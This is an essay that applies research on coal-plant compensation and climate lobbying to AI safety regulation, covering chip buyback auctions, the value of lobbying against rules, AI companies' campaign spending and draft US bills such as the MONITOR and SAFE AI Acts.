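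The paper's title calls compensation "necessary", but a correlation between payments and ambition can't establish that. A country with many young coal plants will avoid more emissions by closing them, and will also have more workers, towns and companies asking for help. Payments would therefore rise with ambition even if every government could have closed its plants without paying anyone. The money may also have come first, since Indonesia and Vietnam could promise more once richer countries offered to pay. The study measures promises, so it can't show whether the countries that pay more will close more plants.

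Scott and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom, by contrast, added a national carbon charge from 2013 that made coal uncompetitive, and did not compensate plant owners. They think this was possible because British unions, utilities and heavy industry had less political power than their German counterparts. So governments may need to offer compensation only where opponents can block a closure.

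*Delaying the Energy Transition* (Aspuru, 2026) provides better evidence on who blocks plant closures. Stricter US pollution limits forced coal plants to install filters or close, and state regulators had to approve the spending at about two-thirds of plants. Where approval was needed, an extra hundred miners employed nearby made a plant 9.5% more likely to install an expensive filter, which let it keep burning local coal. Plants that didn't need approval showed no such effect. In Aspuru's model, compensating local mines would speed up closures as much as a carbon tax of $60 a tonne. That result is a simulation, but it suggests that paying a plant's owner may not help if the opposition comes from its suppliers.

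### A reverse auction for chips

Suppose a government wants to retire 200,000 of the country's 300,000 AI chips to cut its computing capacity. Three companies own 100,000 each. Company A would give up its chips for $4,000 apiece, B for $7,000 and C for $10,000. If they all bid honestly, the government buys from A and B for $1.1 billion. If A and B guess C's bid, they can each ask for just under $10,000 per chip and together collect almost $2.0 billion.

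Now suppose A and B can spend the money on new chips, which cost $40,000 each and do the work of four old ones.

| | Honest bids | Bids just under $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays | $1.1 billion | Almost $2.0 billion |
| New chips bought with the money | 27,500 | Almost 50,000 |
| Old chips needed to do the same work | 110,000 | Almost 200,000 |
| Net reduction, measured in old chips | 90,000 | Almost none |

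In the second case the government has paid for the companies' upgrade. Forbidding A and B from spending the payment on chips would not help much, because they could use it for salaries and buy chips with the money they saved. Scott and colleagues note that closing some coal plants makes the others more valuable, because electricity becomes scarcer. Retiring chips would similarly raise the rent on those that remain, which would give A and B a stronger reason to buy more and attract new chips from companies that had never taken part in the auction.

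Germany avoided this problem because its plan ruled out new coal plants. A chip auction would need a similar limit on total computing capacity. If the country could have no more than the equivalent of 100,000 old chips, C would have to retire four old chips for each new one it installed. The limit would also make C's capacity more valuable, so the government could pay for part of the auction with a levy on C.

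The government would have to make sure that A and B destroyed their chips or used them only for permitted work. A coal plant can't move to another country, but a company could sell its retired chips abroad and be paid twice.

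## How payment and exemption change lobbying against AI safety rules

The economic case for compensating AI companies is mostly weak, but a government may have to pay them anyway if they are strong enough to block a safety rule, as Germany's lignite owners were when they defeated the climate levy. Payments and exemptions can weaken a company's reason to fight a rule, but they also give it something new to lobby for.

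### What it is worth to stop a rule

Suppose a company owns an asset worth $10 billion that loses value evenly over four years, and a ban would make it worthless. If lobbying can cut the ban's chance of passing by two percentage points, the lobbying is worth up to 2% of what the ban would cost the company.

| Terms of the ban | What the company would lose | Most the lobbying is worth |
|---|---|---|
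| Immediate, no payment | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Delayed two years, no payment | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Immediate, 80% of the loss compensated | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Existing asset exempt | Nothing | Nothing |

These are upper limits. If blocking the ban this year only delays it until next year, the company saves a quarter of the asset's value, and the lobbying is worth $50 million instead of $200 million.

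Compensation also gives a company a reason to lobby for a larger payment. Suppose the ban has an even chance of passing and would pay 80% of the loss. Raising the payment to 90% would bring the company another $1 billion if the ban passed. Lobbying with a one in five chance of winning that increase would be worth $100 million (0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion), compared with $40 million for opposing the ban. So the company may drop its opposition and still spend heavily on lobbying for more money from taxpayers.

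An exemption can turn an owner into a supporter of the ban. If the ban keeps out a rival and raises the value of the exempt asset from $10 billion to $11 billion, a two-percentage-point increase in the ban's chance of passing is worth $20 million to the owner. A rival that had expected to earn $3 billion from the banned product would pay up to $60 million to lower that chance by two points.

The number of owners also matters. If the lobbying campaign costs $150 million, a single company with $10 billion at stake would pay for it. Ten companies with $1 billion each at stake would gain only $20 million apiece, so each would hope the others paid. A fairly small number of very large companies own AI computing, which makes organised opposition easier.

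### What companies spend in practice

Companies that lobby on US climate policy spend far less than sums like these suggest. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024, revised May 2026) uses federal lobbying reports from 2001 to 2025 to estimate that these companies spent an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 a year lobbying for it. Oil and gas companies spent the most against it, about $262 million over the period, followed by utilities with $251 million.

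Lobbying can have a large effect even when spending is low. Leippold and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode that lobbying cut the chance of passing the Waxman-Markey bill, a plan to cap US carbon emissions, by 13 percentage points. In the example above, a campaign with that much effect would be worth $1.3 billion to the owner. The spending estimates also leave out state lobbying, and the main figures leave out trade associations.

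Companies' lobbying spending follows what they have to lose or gain. Firms with more carbon-intensive businesses spend more against climate policy relative to their size, while firms with more green patents spend more in favour. Among electricity companies, those that depend on coal and gas lobby more against climate policy, and those that rely on nuclear power lobby more for it. This fits the idea that assets shape lobbying, but the study didn't compare rules that offered relief with rules that didn't, so it can't show how much a payment reduces opposition.

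The estimates also depend on a guess about each company's position, because US lobbying reports don't have to state one. If the executives or lobbyists behind a report donated mostly to Republicans, the study usually counts it as opposing climate policy. These guesses agreed well with other evidence. But the method would work badly for AI safety, which has supporters and opponents in both parties.

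### Owners who could lose everything

The calculation treats a $10 billion loss as exactly ten times as bad as a $1 billion loss, which may be wrong if the larger loss would wipe out the owner. In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale call politics "existential" when an owner could entirely lose a centrally important asset. Oil companies and coal towns then fight for their survival, which is harder to bargain over than a somewhat lower profit.

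In their model, an owner's political power also depends on the value of its assets. A valuable asset provides money for lobbying, and politicians hesitate to damage an economically important asset even if nobody lobbies them. A climate policy that lowers the value of oil fields therefore weakens the people most likely to oppose the next policy. But if oil companies defeat early policies, they keep the money and influence to defeat later ones.

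If this is right, a payment that lets a company survive could reduce its opposition by more than the calculation implies. Companies that do little besides develop AI models would be in the most danger. Amazon and Google could lose their best model and still have other large businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI probably couldn't survive for long without one. A ban on one model would still threaten a developer less than an oil company is threatened when its wells can produce only oil, because the developer's chips would keep some value.

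Colgan and colleagues point out that selling an asset does not remove opposition to rules that threaten it, because the buyer has the same interest in protecting the asset. If the owner of a data centre sold it before a limit on computing power took effect, the new owner would have a reason to fight the limit.

The owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal homes and fisheries, are on the other side of their model. Paterson, in *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, replies that these owners have had little political effect. The Maldives could disappear under the sea, yet its emissions rose steeply while it expanded tourism. Because warming follows emissions after a long delay, owners may not feel the danger until it is too late to save their property. Paterson would instead put the owners of solar farms, railways and other low-carbon investments on that side, because their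 businesses grow as climate policy succeeds. He also thinks people defend coal, meat and cars partly because of what these mean to them, which asset values can't measure.

Paterson's objection seems even stronger for AI. A bank or hospital that a future AI accident might damage has little reason to lobby today, since it can't know whether it will be a victim. Companies that test models, audit developers or sell security would earn money from a safety rule immediately. Lawmakers who want a rule to last may therefore gain more from creating work for these companies than from waiting for possible victims to organise. (The auditors would have their own interests, including an interest in not upsetting the developers who pay them.)

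### Why owners may not believe a promise to pay

A promise of compensation can win a company's support only if the company expects to be paid. Achim Hagen, Niko Jaakkola and Angelika Vogt explain in IAEE Energy Forum (2019) why a company might doubt this. A climate policy imposes costs immediately, but the benefits that could fund compensation arrive years later. By then, the policy may have shrunk the old industry and changed who holds power, so a new government gains nothing by keeping the promise.

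If a ban weakens its opponents, as Colgan and colleagues expect, it also weakens the people who would insist on payment, so a developer offered compensation in five years would be sensible to keep fighting the ban. A government could solve much of this problem by paying when the ban starts, or by signing a contract that a court would enforce, as US courts did for the savings banks that bought failing rivals.

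The form of the payment also affects future opposition. Hagen and his colleagues warn that protecting a declining industry preserves its influence, so the protection tends to last too long. Paying workers and owners while the industry shrinks avoids that. Similarly, an AI company that receives money for a banned model could spend it on lobbying, but it would no longer have that model to defend. An exemption would let the company keep the model and the income from it.

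An owner may also refuse a fair offer because it expects a better one later. Germany's coal auctions reduced this problem by lowering the maximum price over time and threatening to close the last plants without payment. A government that keeps raising its offer to AI companies would give them a reason to wait.

In *All or nothing*, Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020) model a government that announces a carbon tax but has reasons to change it after companies have invested, either because of lobbying or because it wants revenue. The change strands the companies' assets. If investors foresee this, the only policies the government can stick to are no tax or a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels.

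The earlier worked example shows why a promise to keep a levy moderate can fail. The asset costs 100, earns 130 and has a salvage value of 20. If the government announces a levy of 20, a company that believes the announcement expects to keep 110, so it builds. Once the asset exists, the company will keep running it under any levy below 110, because closing it brings in only 20. A government that wants revenue can therefore raise the levy to 100. A company that foresees this doesn't build, so the government collects nothing.

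In Kalkuhl and colleagues' model, the fear of stranded assets produces the extreme result, but no assets are stranded once investors predict policy correctly. The outcome depends on the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil resources, not on that of energy firms. The closest equivalent to these owners in AI might be the owners of scarce sites with large grid connections. But the comparison is loose, because developers replace their AI models within months and can change them to meet a new rule. A moderate AI rule therefore seems easier to sustain than a moderate tax on fifty-year-old power plants.

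### When paying changes a politician's decision

Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, call payments to a policy's losers "appeasement". In their model, a politician weighs the welfare of citizens, who supply votes, against that of businesses, which supply campaign money. In a simplified version, a rule benefits citizens by 12 and costs businesses 10, of which taxpayers can refund 8.

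| | Citizens count for 40%, businesses for 60% | Citizens count for 60%, businesses for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.2 | 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 10 = 3.2 |
| Payment of 8 | 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 |

The politician supports the rule when the result is positive. Payment changes the decision only where businesses have more influence than citizens. Where citizens have more influence, the rule would pass anyway, and payment makes the rule less attractive because taxpayers fund the payment.

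It is hard to say which column describes the United States. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention a poll by their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. If that support lasts and affects how people vote, lawmakers have less need to pay compensation.

Srivastav and Rafaty cite Germany's payments to lignite owners as a warning that appeasement on its own can cost too much. They think the public needs another source of pressure, such as lawsuits, to limit the payments. Relief can also take forms other than money. From 2015, the Climate Leadership Council, a US group, promoted a carbon tax that would have protected oil and gas companies from lawsuits over their past emissions. Many environmental groups were outraged, while others accepted the protection as necessary for a deal. The council dropped it in 2019.

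Compensation can be wrong even when it works. Colgan and colleagues note that Britain compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. The British payments helped get abolition through Parliament, but the money went to the owners, not to the people they had enslaved.

### Four predictions about AI companies

The theories lead to predictions that events could prove wrong:

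- If a law exempts existing models, the companies that own them will oppose it less than companies still developing theirs.
- If a law starts late, its opponents will use the time to seek another delay or repeal.
- If companies expect payment for a future ban, they will build faster than they otherwise would.
- A company's opposition to safety rules will grow as it spends more on assets that such rules could devalue.

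No major US law has yet restricted new AI models while exempting old ones, so the prediction about exemptions remains mostly untested. US bills more often exempt small companies. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, applied only to developers with large research budgets to spare smaller ones its requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups, has been one of the main opponents of state AI safety laws, even though by the same logic investors in small developers should have little reason to oppose bills that exempt them. The firm may expect its start-ups to outgrow the exemptions, and it also owns shares in larger developers such as OpenAI.

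The evidence on delay is better. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, with enforcement set to begin in February 2026. In August 2025, after heavy lobbying, legislators postponed it by five months. European companies also obtained a delay to the EU AI Act before its rules for high-risk systems began to apply. But delay doesn't always lead legislators to back down. California's law on training data took effect on schedule, fifteen months after the governor signed it, and xAI sued only a few days before then. California's safety law SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, which left little time for a campaign against it.

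Nobody has promised to compensate AI companies for a future ban, so their rapid building isn't evidence that such a promise speeds construction. A model by the economist Huleux shows how it could, since investors who expect both a carbon tax and a bailout may keep investing in polluting capital. A short-sighted government is also tempted to announce a future bailout because the announcement raises output immediately. German share prices suggested that coal investors did expect compensation.

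In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking such a guarantee, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout. The guarantee would have covered business risks as well as losses from new rules. A fair test of how the prospect of compensation affects investment would be whether orders for chips and data centres rose more after lawmakers started to discuss it than they did in countries where lawmakers had not.

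### Campaign money and sunk spending

Campaign donations show that AI companies disagree about regulation, but their spending on computing does not explain the disagreement well. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised $125 million that year for the 2026 midterm elections. Meta funded its own groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

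These were early donations, so they don't measure how much each side had spent by election day. They only partly fit the prediction about sunk spending. Meta had spent enormous sums on data centres, but so had Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which were not among the founding donors to Leading the Future. Anthropic had committed to very large purchases of computing power but funded the other side.

At first, Anthropic's record seems to fit the prediction better. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53. By the following autumn its compute commitments had grown to hundreds of billions of dollars, and in October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous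 release. He concluded that the company's business interests had won.

But the order that shut down Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 could explain the same change. A company that had just received such an order would want stronger limits on them even if it had invested very little. Separating the two explanations would require comparing Anthropic with a developer that had spent as much but had never received such an order.

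Companies have mostly asked for relief from the rules rather than money. European executives wanted a two-year pause, and Nvidia complained that it had no grace period, then campaigned to reopen the Chinese market. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed certain federal or European safety arrangements. Several companies and investors have lobbied for a federal law that would override state AI laws. These requests cost taxpayers nothing directly, so they are easier to defend publicly than a demand for compensation. They may also be worth more to companies, because a federal law that blocked future state rules would protect models they haven't built yet.

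Pro-safety groups have paid less attention to relief. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations sent the Senate their minimum demands, including binding government standards, independent evaluations and the right of states to go further. They took no position on exemptions for existing models, delays or payment. If these questions come up late in the negotiations, the companies may be the only ones with a detailed proposal.

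### Companies that supported rules on themselves

Asset values can explain some support for regulation. Colgan and colleagues note that a polluting company may back a climate rule that hurts its rivals more, and that Exxon supported a modest carbon tax to prevent stricter rules. A large AI developer could similarly welcome testing requirements that a smaller competitor would struggle to afford, or a weak federal law that made a stronger one less likely.

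Some of the rules also added little to the costs of the companies that endorsed them. Anthropic, for example, already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, so its endorsement is weak evidence of whether it would accept a ban on its best-selling model. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have protected Anthropic from future costs. His opposition is harder to explain by a wish to protect the value of the company's assets, although it also supported Anthropic's reputation for safety, which helps it attract customers and staff.

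In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Two months later, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

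Many of the signatories probably own shares that a strict limit could devalue, so fear of an accident is a plausible motive for signing. But they signed a request for tools that would make a limit possible, not for the limit itself. An international limit would also hurt each company less than slowing down alone, because its rivals would have to slow down too.

A limit on the pace of progress could make existing models more valuable. Suppose a model earns $3 billion a year until a rival releases a better one, which would normally take a year. If a limit delays the better model by another year, the first developer earns an extra $3 billion. Companies that sell chips for the next generation of models, however, would lose orders. A limit could therefore divide AI developers from their suppliers, and a developer that supports one isn't necessarily acting against its financial interests.

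### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

Two federal proposals from late 2026 allow a better test of the predictions. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and then a discussion draft. The act would combine safety standards with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

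Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. They mention no compensation or exemption for existing models in either proposal, though their summary is short and could easily have omitted such a clause.

The 18-month delay should reduce opposition from companies with models already on sale, because a model that loses its value evenly over 18 months would be worth nothing by the time the main rules began. The $10 billion asset that lasts four years would still be worth $6.25 billion. If the rules then made it worthless, lobbying that cut the draft's chances by two percentage points would be worth up to $125 million to the owner. Owners of chips and buildings should therefore object more than owners of current models.

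The delay would also give opponents an election in which to fight the law before it starts. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election and just before a new Congress met. Hashim and colleagues expect in their newsletter that AI campaign spending in 2028 will far exceed what groups spent in the midterms. If the prediction about delay is right, much of that money will go towards repealing or postponing the law before it takes effect. A start date in early 2028 would leave less time for this and shorten the period without protection.

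Lobbying against the emergency power is harder to predict. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that an order will destroy its $10 billion asset, its expected loss is $500 million, and lobbying that cuts the chance of the power being enacted by two percentage points is worth only $10 million. But if Colgan and colleagues are right about total loss, a company that depends on one model may fight much harder than this. Lawmakers could reduce that fear without paying compensation by requiring evidence of danger for each order and a quick hearing afterward.

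The SAFE AI draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they use to develop them. Developers and chip suppliers are most likely to disagree over these limits. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Climate Leadership Council's plan would have protected oil companies from lawsuits, so AI companies may well ask for similar protection in return for accepting the rest of the bill.

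For the MONITOR Act, the most important transition question is whether a model already on the market needs approval. If it doesn't, its developer can keep selling it while a newcomer waits for a licence, and the two should lobby on opposite sides. Companies would also have a reason to release models before the law started, as they do under the EU's exemption. If every model needs approval, established developers and newcomers have more reason to oppose the bill together. Their opposition may still be milder than a licensing law would usually provoke, because the bill would, according to Hashim and colleagues, in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to new models.

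The two proposals also differ in who would earn money from them. The MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations to check models, while the SAFE AI draft puts government evaluators inside the companies. If Paterson is right, the MONITOR Act would become harder to repeal after a few years because a growing industry of private evaluators would defend it. The SAFE AI draft would have fewer commercial defenders, but its evaluators would not depend on AI companies for their income.

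Neither bill would override stronger state laws, which much of the industry has wanted most. If large developers still oppose both bills after lawmakers add generous delays and exemptions for existing models, but accept them once the bills override state laws, protecting the value of their existing assets was probably not their main concern.
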